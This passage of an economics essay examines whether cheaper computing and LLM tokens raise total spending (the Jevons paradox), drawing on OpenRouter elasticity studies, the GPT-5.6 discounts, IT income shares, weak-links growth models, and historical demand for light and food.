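| The date and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each provider's usual sales of each model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The regression that holds only the date constant compares different models. Better models cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. Holding the model constant removes this bias and almost doubles the coefficient. The last regression also allows for cheap providers that are better in ways the other controls miss, and for events that affect all the sellers of a model on the same day. It measures whether a provider gains tokens when its price falls relative to the prices of other sellers of the same model.

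The estimate's standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the data don't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. There are other reasons for caution. By December 2025 open-source models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens, and nearly half of all tokens were used for programming. OpenRouter also lets users leave the choice of provider to its routing software, which takes price into account, so some of the measured response may come from the software rather than from customers. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary and say they couldn't fully remove the endogeneity of price.

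### From one provider to the whole market

They nevertheless conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, because the elasticity for the whole market must be substantially smaller than the one for a single provider. This is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose users of a particular language model buy Q tokens in total, and that provider i's share of them, s_i, is proportional to p_i^(−θ). The number θ measures how readily users switch providers. Suppose also that Q falls with the average price, with elasticity ε. If provider i raises its price by one per cent, its sales fall by about

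θ(1 − s_i) + ε · s_i per cent.

For a provider with 5 per cent of the market, 95 per cent of the weight is on switching. The last regression in the table puts all of the weight on switching. It gives each model its own constant on each day, which removes every change in the model's total use, so it estimates θ. The data behind the 1.11 therefore contain no direct information about ε.

When provider i raises its price by one per cent, each competitor's sales change by s_i(θ − ε) per cent. If ε were larger than θ, competitors would lose sales when provider i became more expensive. This is hard to believe of firms selling the same model, so ε is very probably below θ, and hence below about 1.1. By the same reasoning, demand for all models together probably responds less to price than demand for one model, since a price cut for one model takes some users from others.

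This second step is less certain because models can complement each other. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes a programming job in which one version of GPT-5.6, Sol, makes the plan and a cheaper version, Luna, carries it out and tests the result. A price cut for Luna could increase the use of Sol as well. It is unclear how often developers work this way, but where they do, the elasticity for the whole market could exceed the elasticity for a single model.

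The elasticity θ is also strikingly low. At θ = 1.11, a provider offering the same model for 10 per cent less sells only about 12 per cent more tokens. Demirer and colleagues found unexpectedly large price differences between providers. Buyers evidently don't pay close attention to prices from day to day, and people who are slow to change supplier may be even slower to find new uses for a cheaper service. So the estimate puts a bound on how much buyers respond within days, but it is much weaker evidence of how they respond over years.

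Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, whose chief executive, Nadella, said at the start of the year that the Jevons paradox was occurring again. Their finding is a little more credible because it goes against their employer's claim.

### Which price fell?

Any estimate over a longer period has to decide what counts as the price. The cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token barely changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million for the text they sent in, and fluctuated between about $2 and $4 for the text they got back. Customers had moved to better models. On a combined index of benchmark scores, the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 at the end of the year. (These averages leave out the discounts that many sellers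 give on text they have processed before, which may be part of the reason why Bain found a falling price and Demirer and colleagues found a flat one.)

The average price paid did not fall, so by that measure all the growth in OpenRouter's tokens came from shifts in demand. The price of a fixed level of capability fell enormously, but few buyers stayed at that level. To combine the two measures, we would need to know how much a better token is worth compared with a worse one, and Demirer and colleagues warn that a point on the capability index may not mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

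Buyers also mostly used models weaker than the best available. In December 2025, nine tenths of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best scored above 0.7. Translation used the weakest models on average and programming the strongest. For many jobs, the extra quality was evidently not worth the price.

New model launches offer another way to look for growth in the whole market. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Most launches produced no visible jump in total tokens above the existing trend. Demirer and colleagues named xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 as the exception, and thought Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had also enlarged the market. Both were fast and cheap, and neither was among the most capable models, which fits the idea that low prices bring in new uses. But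 these are only two cases, and the method assumes that nothing else affected demand at the time of launch.

The Journal of Economic Perspectives published a version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in 2026. Its abstract repeats that the price of a given capability fell a thousandfold, but does not include an elasticity among the main findings.

### Other estimates for tokens

*State of AI* (2026), a less careful reading of OpenRouter's data, covers 100 trillion tokens and calls demand inelastic overall, citing the heavy use of expensive models. This evidence has the same problem with quality, because people may pay more for a better model and still buy more of it if it gets cheaper. The report also finds some evidence of a Jevons paradox, because people used very cheap models for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. As with coal, spending would have to rise too, not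 only the quantity used.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, tried to address endogeneity with instruments. The study covers weekly use from August 2025 to February 2026, when OpenRouter's weekly tokens tripled. Individual models' prices hardly changed in that time, and those changes made up only 0.02 per cent of the variation in prices. That was almost nothing from which to measure a response, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones, and used each group's average price. The average can change because a company changes a price, models enter or leave the group, or users shift between models. Lisk used the number and quality of competing products as instruments, assuming that these affect demand for a product only through its price and its position among similar products.

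The resulting elasticity was 0.78 for an average product. Lisk couldn't observe use outside OpenRouter, so this figure assumes that the whole market is twice the size of OpenRouter. If the market is one and a half times the size, the elasticity becomes 1.10, which moves the estimate from below 1 to above it.

Lisk's equations also imply an elasticity for all the products together. If every price falls by one per cent, users have no reason to switch between products, so the only gain comes from outside. The estimated coefficient on price is 0.211 and half of the market is outside, so total use rises by about 0.1 per cent. Comparing this with 0.78 shows how much of a product's elasticity can come from switching. But the 0.1 means little, because Lisk fixed the outside share at one half in every week, so the data could not show the whole market growing or shrinking in response to price.

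### The GPT-5.6 discounts

From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter sold two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, at half price. OpenAI also cut its own prices from 30 July, so for most of the period Terra cost 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with the weeks before. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by only 11 per cent.

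If we attribute the whole increase to price, the price elasticity ε was about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Customers spent roughly 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna, which looks like a Jevons paradox, but these figures cover only two products of one company on one marketplace. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from other companies.

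Those shares don't show how much use was new, because they add up to 100 per cent whether or not the total grows. But the same page reports that OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, which implies that OpenRouter's total tokens grew by roughly 15 per cent at most. That is close to Sol's 11 per cent growth. Most competitors processed somewhat more tokens, so not all of the discounted use came at their expense, but the total grew much less than Luna did.

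The half-price offer applied only to purchases through OpenRouter, so some of the added use there may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought directly from OpenAI. Developers may also have brought forward work that they would otherwise have done in September. The models had gone on sale only on 9 July, so customers were still discovering them during the weeks that OpenRouter used for comparison.

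The rise in use after 14 August is even harder to explain by price. The price of Terra and Luna doubled when the half-price offer ended, yet over the next six days customers used 38 per cent more tokens per day on them than during the discount. A shift in demand explains this much better than the price change does. About 32 per cent of the customers who had used the two models during the discount used them again afterwards, and 18 per cent used them at least as much as before. OpenRouter later wrote that the higher volume was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. The discount may have led these customers to try the models and build them into their work. If so, the temporary price cut had a lasting effect, but six days is too short to know, and these customers may have had other reasons to use them more.

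### The long run

Demirer and colleagues leave open how much use responds to price in the long run. Firms take time to decide whether to use language models and for what, so day-to-day price changes might have little effect even if a price decline over several years has a large one. Demirer and colleagues note that the huge growth in tokens is consistent with a large long-run effect, but it is equally consistent with better models attracting users who would have paid the old price. Because the price of a given capability fell while the best models improved, we can't tell the two explanations apart from one short history.

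Simulated markets, like the one in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, can't settle the question either, because their builders have to specify how much each additional use is worth to the buyers. Demand will be elastic if they give the buyers many uses worth slightly less than the current price, since a price cut will then bring in a lot of new use, and inelastic if they include only a few.

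The evidence is therefore weakest for the claim that cheaper computing by itself makes people spend more on it, which is the claim a comparison with machines would need most. Over days and weeks, the price elasticity of demand for the whole token market is probably below 1, so lower prices alone would reduce spending. Spending rose anyway, which suggests that better models and new users were a large part of the reason.

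## Has demand for computing ever levelled off?

The responses economists have measured over days and weeks are poor evidence of whether buyers eventually have enough computing. A longer record is better evidence, but whether demand has levelled off depends on what we count. The number of operations computers perform has kept growing. American spending on computing grew slowly after 2000, and the share of income that businesses earned from their computers fell by almost a third. A few markets, such as personal computers, stopped growing, usually while people moved to another kind of computing.

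### Operations

The world's total computing is not known to have levelled off, though the computing used for single jobs does, as it did for payroll. Nobody seems to have reported a year in which the total fell. The record is incomplete, since Hilbert and López's estimates stop in 2007 and the data-centre figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite cover only 2010 to 2018.

The clearest slowdown is among supercomputers, which the Top500 list has ranked by a standard test since 1993. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reported that their speed grew by 82 per cent a year between 2007 and 2016, when the fastest performed 93 × 10^15 operations per second. At that pace the fastest machine would have passed 10^18 in about 2020, but Frontier did not reach that speed until 2022. El Capitan led the list in November 2024 at 1.74 × 10^18, which means the top speed had grown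 by only about 42 per cent a year since 2016.

Growth slowed but did not stop, and the slowdown may have little to do with demand. Engineers were running into the heat limits that also slowed the fall in processor prices, and governments buy most of these machines on fixed budgets. The list also leaves out most of the GPU clusters that AI companies build for themselves.

### The share of income

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that computers matter less to the economy than their abundance suggests, and he uses the share of income they earn as evidence. His slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) plot this share as a percentage of value added in American private business. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and it is divided between wages and returns on capital. The chart covers only the returns businesses earn on information technology,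 so it leaves out the phones and games consoles that households buy.

The chart uses figures from Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The share rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. In an earlier talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones gave lower figures, which he described as shares of GDP. They rose from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent in the 1990s, then fell from 3 to 2 per cent. Private business produces about three quarters of American GDP, so the different denominator would explain most of the gap. The share falls by about a third in both versions.

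The share can fall even while use grows rapidly. The share is p · Q / Y, where Y is income. Between 2000 and 2023 American GDP grew 2.7-fold in dollars and about 1.6-fold after inflation. If private business grew at the same rate, a fall in the share from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent means that the income paid to computers rose about 1.9-fold in dollars, and only 1.1-fold after inflation. Suppose computing also got 20 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods, which is close to the average for ordinary processors in Coyle and Hampton's series. The price then fell about 170-fold and the quantity rose about 190-fold. Because the economy also grew, use rose only about 120-fold relative to its size, which is less than the fall in price, so the share fell.

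If A, the quantity demanded at a fixed price, grew in step with the economy, these figures imply an ε of about 0.93. The price fell so far that even this slightly inelastic demand cut the share by almost a third. By the same reasoning, the rising share of the late 1990s implies an ε slightly above 1, though firms were then replacing old machines before the year 2000 and investing heavily in the internet. Measured from before the boom, the share fell only from 3.7 to 3.0 per cent.

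### Has AI changed the trend?

Jones's series uses data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2024, so it probably misses most of the recent AI investment. Spending has jumped since then. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* reports that information equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of all American business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026) shows that the yearly rate of spending on equipment and software rose 19 per cent, from $1,311 billion in early 2025 to $1,562 billion a year later. Some of that spending is on software, which is not computing in the sense of the amount of arithmetic done.

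Jones's share measures the money earned from machines, which comes later than the money invested in them, if it comes at all. Roytburg put AI investment at roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year, or about 2.7 per cent of the value added by private business. Servers last perhaps five years, and the buildings last longer. To avoid losing money, a firm that keeps spending at this rate must eventually earn at least as much from the equipment each year. So if the boom lasts and pays off, computing's share should rise well above 3 per cent, unless firms cut their other spending on computers. If the share does not rise, much of the investment will probably have been a mistake.

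The boom is also mostly American. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, reports that investment in computers in Canada and the United Kingdom is still below its 2022 highs. Firms there may be renting American machines instead of buying their own, so the lower investment is weak evidence that they want less computing.

Renting also makes the income figures harder to interpret. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), argues that the national accounts treat a firm's payment for cloud services as an ordinary purchase, although economically some of it is for the use of capital. The returns then appear in the software industry instead of in the firms that use the computing. Jones's series covers private business as a whole, so it should still count an American cloud company's machines, but part of what customers pay for computing may appear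 as a return on something else. The draft also notes that the income share of software-related assets has been rising, so businesses may have moved some of their spending from machines to programs.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti attribute the falling share to weak links, the scarce steps in production that limit output however cheap the other steps become. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Office work has weak links too. Jones writes in the abstract of his essay that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

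Their model treats production as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. A number σ measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. The simplest case has two tasks, computing C and everything else H, with σ at 0.5:

1/Y = a/C + (1−a)/H

Here a is computing's initial share of income, and C and H both start at 1. If a is 4 per cent and computing rises a hundredfold while H stays the same, output rises by about 4 per cent. Computing's share of income falls to about 0.04 per cent, because the extra computing is worth very little without more of everything else.

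The actual share fell far less than that, even though use probably rose more than a hundredfold. In this model, this is because firms kept giving machines new tasks. Faster machines lower the share of income that machines earn, and each newly automated task raises it again. When computing is a small part of costs and its set of tasks is fixed, ε roughly equals σ, so it would be 0.3 to 0.5 at the values Jones and Tonetti use. The estimate from the income record was about 0.93. New uses would account for the difference, which fits the earlier guess that they absorbed much of the growth in capacity.

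Jones and Tonetti try to measure the effect of new tasks for machines of every kind, not only computers. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, they estimate that if American firms had automated nothing new after 1950, capital would now earn at most 0.4 per cent of business income instead of 42 per cent. The estimate depends on how fast automation happened, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list 150 tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over. They call this measurement "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little confidence, though the direction of the effect follows from the model.

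In the same model, the value of unlimited computing is limited. If tasks that currently account for a share s of costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The slides apply this formula to software, which they put at 2 per cent of the economy, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
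|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The paper's later version uses a σ of 0.3, which gives a 19 per cent gain for cognitive work, the same figure that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports from the published essay. All of these gains are one-time, and they show how much the conclusion depends on σ, especially when the automated share is large.

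Most studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour find elasticities below 1, which is part of the evidence for a σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. They also cite the falling income share of computers. That is weaker evidence, because the falling share is one of the things that weak links are supposed to explain, and a slower supply of new uses could also have caused it.

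### If automation removes the weak links

Weak links limit the value of computing only while machines can't do the scarce tasks. An AI that could choose which matrix to invert, and a robot that could carry out the resulting plan, would remove two of these weak links. Spending could then shift towards computing, and the past 25 years would be a poor guide to future demand.

Jones and Tonetti accept this possibility, and disagree with more optimistic forecasters mainly about timing. If automation continues at its historical pace, they project growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth in their model explodes, but not until around 2060, because the last weak links hold it back. In Jones's slides, growth in this faster case reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026)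 expects at least 30 per cent by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

Some weak links are physical. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics take time to change. If land and natural resources stay scarce after machines have taken over the thinking, their owners may collect most of the income, and computing's share of income could keep falling.

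We can't tell from the record so far which of these will happen. In the January simulations, Jones and Tonetti found that output follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether capital's share of income eventually goes to 100 per cent or to zero. If output looks so similar for that long under opposite outcomes, 25 years of a slowly falling share for computers is weak evidence about the eventual outcome.

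### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus tested whether the goods whose prices fall fastest gain or lose a share of consumer spending, to find out whether growth would speed up as spending shifted towards them. American statistics divide consumption into 89 categories and go back to 1929, but he could follow only 48 categories over the whole period. He regressed the change in the logarithm of each category's share of spending on the change in the logarithm of its relative price. If nothing else affected the shares, ε equals 1 minus the coefficient, so a positive coefficient means inelastic demand.

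| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

Over the long run, categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share, as Nordhaus concludes. But most of that result comes from the two decades after the Second World War. Since 1969 the relation has been close to zero, and in the most recent period it has the opposite sign, though not significantly so. The test also assumes that as people get richer, they are no more likely to spend the extra money on categories whose prices fell fast than on others. If they are, an income effect would look like a price effect.

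Nordhaus then looked at six categories of information goods for 1990 to 2012. Their combined share of consumption rose, but three of them lost share. Information equipment's share grew by 4.7 per cent a year while its relative price fell by 21 per cent a year, which would imply an ε of about 1.2. Video equipment got 11 per cent cheaper a year and still lost share. The share spent on internet access grew by almost 25 per cent a year while its price fell by only 5 per cent, because households were getting connected for the first time. He found no consistent pattern of elastic demand, and six categories are too few for much statistical analysis.

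For businesses, he compared the value of each type of equipment with the value of all private capital, including buildings and machinery. He then calculated an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when a type of capital makes up a larger share of the total as it gets cheaper.

| Type of capital | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
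| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

Computers fell from 0.7 per cent of private capital in 1990 to 0.5 per cent in 2012, while software rose from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. Nordhaus's figures are consistent with Jones's finding that something weakened after 2000, and also with firms shifting money from machines to programs. The figures end before the AI boom. These elasticities are simple ratios of changes in share to changes in price, so they reflect everything else that changed as well as buyers' responses to price.

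### Computers and phones

Personal computer sales are the most familiar example of a plateau. The research firm IDC estimated that manufacturers shipped about 350 million PCs in 2011 and about 260 million in 2018. Shipments rose to about 350 million again in 2021, when many people were working and studying at home, and fell back to about 260 million by 2023. Smartphones took over many of the tasks people had bought home computers for, such as email, photographs and browsing.

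Smartphone sales then levelled off as well. By IDC's estimates, they peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016 and were about 1.24 billion in 2024. No later device has sold in comparable numbers. Most adults who want a smartphone and can afford one now have one, and need only one at a time. People also keep their phones longer, perhaps because the newest model does little that the old one can't.

These are plateaus in the number of machines. Each year's phones are faster than the last, so the capacity sold can keep growing while unit sales fall. Much of the new computing for phone owners also happens in data centres, which do most of the arithmetic when someone searches the web, watches a recommended video or asks a chatbot a question. The phone market supports Wiesner and colleagues' claim that a particular kind of computing eventually reaches the limits of its market, but phone owners went on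 to use more computing of another kind.

### Eyes and ears

Sound is the clearest case of a use that reached a physical limit. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, and a recording needs a little more than two samples per cycle to capture them. The compact disc, which went on sale in 1982, uses 44,100 samples a second. In *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop Inserted into High-Resolution Audio Playback*, Brad Meyer and David Moran (2007) played listeners high-resolution recordings, sometimes passing the signal through a stage that reduced it to CD quality. The listeners told the two apart in 276 of 554 trials, no better than guessing. In *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation*, Joshua Reiss (2016) combined 18 experiments and found that listeners did slightly better than chance, and that trained listeners were right about 60 per cent of the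 time.

Two formats with better sound than the CD appeared around 2000, but neither caught on, and music playback has hardly needed more computing since. Headphones and phones now also process sound for other purposes, such as cancelling background noise and turning speech into text, so demand kept growing after playback levelled off. These uses solve different problems, and nobody could have predicted them from the demand for better recordings.

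Pictures have a similar but higher limit. By the traditional standard, a person with normal sight can distinguish details one sixtieth of a degree apart, or 60 pixels per degree, so someone sitting more than about 2.2 metres from a 55-inch television gains nothing from resolution above ordinary high definition. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) reports a finer limit of about 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white detail, which increases the distance to about 3.4 metres. Viewing distances in many living rooms are already close to one of these two figures.

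Computing for pictures kept growing after sharpness reached its limit, because the arithmetic behind each pixel can increase without adding pixels. Pixar needed about 800,000 machine-hours to render *Toy Story* in 1995, and reportedly over 100 million processor-hours, on much faster processors, for *Monsters University* in 2013. Most of the extra work went into things like fur and the way light bounces between surfaces. Games have also used more computing to show more frames per second and more realistic light. There is presumably a limit to how realistic a picture can look too, but it comes later than the limit on sharpness.

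### Electricity in data centres

Data centres' electricity use was almost flat from 2010 to 2018, and has since risen fast. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), whom Wiesner and colleagues cite, estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2010 and 205 in 2018, about 1 per cent of the world's electricity. The computing work grew much faster, so the energy used for each unit of work fell by about 20 per cent a year.

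Much of the saving came from moving work from companies' own server rooms, where machines often sat idle in badly cooled buildings, to large cloud data centres that shared each machine among many customers. By 2018 about 89 per cent of the work ran in cloud centres. A company can make that move only once, so savings on this scale could not continue for long.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and that their use had grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017. The 2024 figure is twice Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2018, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same facilities.

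AI was a large part of the rise, but not all of it. Shehabi and colleagues (2024) estimated in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Servers with specialised AI chips went from under 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 to more than 40 in 2023, which is about two fifths of the increase. The rest came from ordinary servers, storage, networks and the cooling for all of this equipment. Rising electricity use alongside better chips looks like the case that Jevons described. But AI also gave people reasons to buy computing that they did not have in 2010, and it is as hard to work out how much of the extra electricity use is due to cheaper computing as it was to answer the same kind of question about Scottish iron.

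## Do human wants explain why new uses keep appearing?

The spreadsheet, the web and then AI each gave people new reasons to buy computing. How far this history applies to machines' demand for computing depends on whether those reasons served aims people already had or came from newly acquired wants.

Light and food have also become far cheaper over the past two centuries. They are easier cases than computing, because we know fairly well what people wanted them for.

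### Light

Light is the closest match to computing, since its price has also fallen by several orders of magnitude and its unit has never changed. That unit, the lumen, measures the visible light a source gives off, and a candle gives about 13. In the mid-1990s Nordhaus, the economist who later traced the price of computation, used a light meter to measure the light from 20 pounds of burning wood and from sesame oil burning in a Roman lamp. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts his results into hours of work. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping firewood produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. The wages for 60 hours of work bought ten days of light from a bulb by 1900, ten years by 1990, and 52 years soon afterwards, with compact fluorescent bulbs. Nordhaus (1996) concluded in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that conventional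 indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century.

The best record of how much light people used is British. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates use from fuel sales and the efficiency of each kind of lamp. It also estimates the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which use rises when income rises by one per cent. Prices in the table are in year-2000 pounds. The share of income is price times use, divided by the paper's figure for income per person.

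| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Light per person, thousand lumen-hours | Share of income | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | 2.0% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The price elasticity of demand for light peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and the income elasticity at about 3.5 in the 1890s. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only relieves the darkness, but that beyond some threshold people can work, study and meet friends at night. Gas first made this possible for the middle classes, and kerosene did so for poorer households from the 1860s. By about 1950 these evening activities were part of ordinary life, and light had gone from a luxury to a necessity. Poor households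 still respond strongly to cheaper light. Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate for rural India in the 1990s that extra use cancelled 50 to 200 per cent of the energy saved by better lamps, compared with 5 to 20 per cent in a review of household studies.

Fouquet and Pearson estimated the elasticities by fitting a statistical model to successive fifty-year windows, and they had to drop some mid-nineteenth-century results because the income elasticities were large and negative. But the decline in responsiveness does not depend on the model. If the income and price elasticities had both been 1 throughout, light per person would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually rose more than 200-fold in the nineteenth and about 50-fold in the twentieth. The quantities are uncertain too, since their earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy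 services* (2006), put the rise per person since 1800 at 6,500-fold, about half of what the later table implies. Fouquet (2016) reports in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* that income elasticities for British energy services in general rose and then fell as the country grew richer.

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, used data from three centuries and six continents and reached a different conclusion. They found that light use per person is close to 0.0072 times income per person divided by the price of light. People would then spend about 0.72 per cent of their income on light whatever their income and the price of light, so both elasticities would be 1. They saw no evidence of saturation. However, their graph covers a 230,000-fold range of use, which makes a threefold error hard to see. Their own figures imply that Britain's share fell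 from 2.1 per cent in 1900 to 1.0 per cent in 1950 and 0.3 per cent in 2000, almost the same decline as in the table above. The United States spent about 0.7 per cent in 2001, more than twice the British share, so the constant is an average of places and periods that differ considerably.

Tsao and colleagues also gave reasons to expect a limit. Offices and living rooms now have about 500 lumens per square metre, which is enough for most people to do most tasks, though official recommendations for similar rooms vary by a factor of up to 20. *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand* (Tsao, Saunders and colleagues, 2010) allows for both a future in which use saturates and one in which people find new uses, such as lighting the outdoors in the evening. People also want darkness at times. Sandia National Laboratories' *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener* quotes Tsao as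 denying that better lamps will keep us "perpetually bathed in light".

Cheap light opened up new activities for a while, and demand was elastic during that time. After that, light use kept rising but the share of income spent on it fell, which is roughly what happened with American business computers after 2000. British light use levelled off in the late twentieth century but had begun to rise again by the time the record ends.

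### Food

Food is the standard example of a want that can be satisfied. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the desire for it is "limited in every man by the narrow capacity of the human stomach". Even if food were free, hardly anyone would eat ten times as much. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel found that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food than richer ones, and economists have confirmed this almost everywhere they have looked. According to the US Department of Agriculture, Americans spent about 17 per cent of their disposable income on food in 1960 and about 11 per cent in 2022. Much of that spending now pays for cooking and service.

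Demand for farm output is only partly limited by how much people can eat. Richer people eat more meat, and a kilogram of beef takes several kilograms of grain to produce. More than a third of the American maize crop now goes to make ethanol for cars, largely because the law requires fuel companies to blend it into petrol. Demand for an input can therefore keep growing after the want that first created it has been satisfied, if somebody finds another want for the input to serve.

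### Where new wants come from

Economists have long disagreed about whether wants can be satisfied the way hunger can. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes supposed that people would be about eight times as well off in a century and thought they might work fifteen hours a week. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. British incomes are now roughly five times what they were in 1930, yet full-time employees still work well over 30 hours a week.

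John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that production creates the wants it satisfies, through firms' advertising and the example of neighbours who already own the product, so growing sales don't show that people lacked anything beforehand. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others, including the want for music and literature, and that this does not make the wants unimportant. Hayek's objection is fair as a point about welfare, but he agrees that the wants were learned, which is what matters for the comparison with machines.

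In *Learning to consume* (2001), the economist Ulrich Witt proposed that people are born with a few wants, acquire others by experience, and have to learn which goods satisfy which wants. He attributed the absence of general satiation partly to the growing variety of goods on sale. Chai reviewed fifteen years of work that followed from this theory in *Tackling Keynes' question* (2017).

George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite position in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable and much the same for everybody. On this view, people want a few basic things, such as health, prestige and pleasure, and use goods and time to produce them. A video call is then a new way to satisfy an old wish to see one's family. If this is right, new uses for computing are mostly new means to unchanging ends, and the history of human demand looks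 more like the behaviour of an agent with a fixed goal. But a broad enough list of basic wants can accommodate any purchase, so we can't use sales figures to determine whether Stigler and Becker or Witt is right.

Some growth models leave out psychology and assume only that demand for each good levels off. Luigi Pasinetti, in *Structural Change and Economic Growth* (1981), argued that an economy that keeps getting better at making the same goods will need fewer and fewer workers, so it must keep finding new goods to maintain full employment. Masanao Aoki and Hiroshi Yoshikawa, in *Demand Saturation-Creation and Economic Growth* (2002), modelled each product's sales as an S-shaped curve that rises to a ceiling. In their model, long-run growth depends on how fast new products arrive.

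A simplified model shows how close to saturation such an economy can be. Suppose the number of products grows at a rate λ, and a product of age a sells a fraction 1 − e^(−κa) of its ceiling, where κ measures how fast it catches on. Averaged over products of all ages, sales settle at κ/(κ+λ) of the ceiling, and total sales keep growing at λ indefinitely. If λ is 3 per cent a year and κ is 20 per cent, the average product sells 87 per cent of its ceiling. If new products stopped arriving, total sales would grow by another 15 per cent and then level off.

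Computing has behaved somewhat like this. Demand from payroll and music playback levelled off, but the total kept growing because search, video and language models came along. One important difference is that λ is given in the model, whereas in computing it depended partly on price, because cheaper arithmetic made many of the new products possible. It also depended on people's inventiveness and on what they were willing to learn to want.

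### If wants stopped changing

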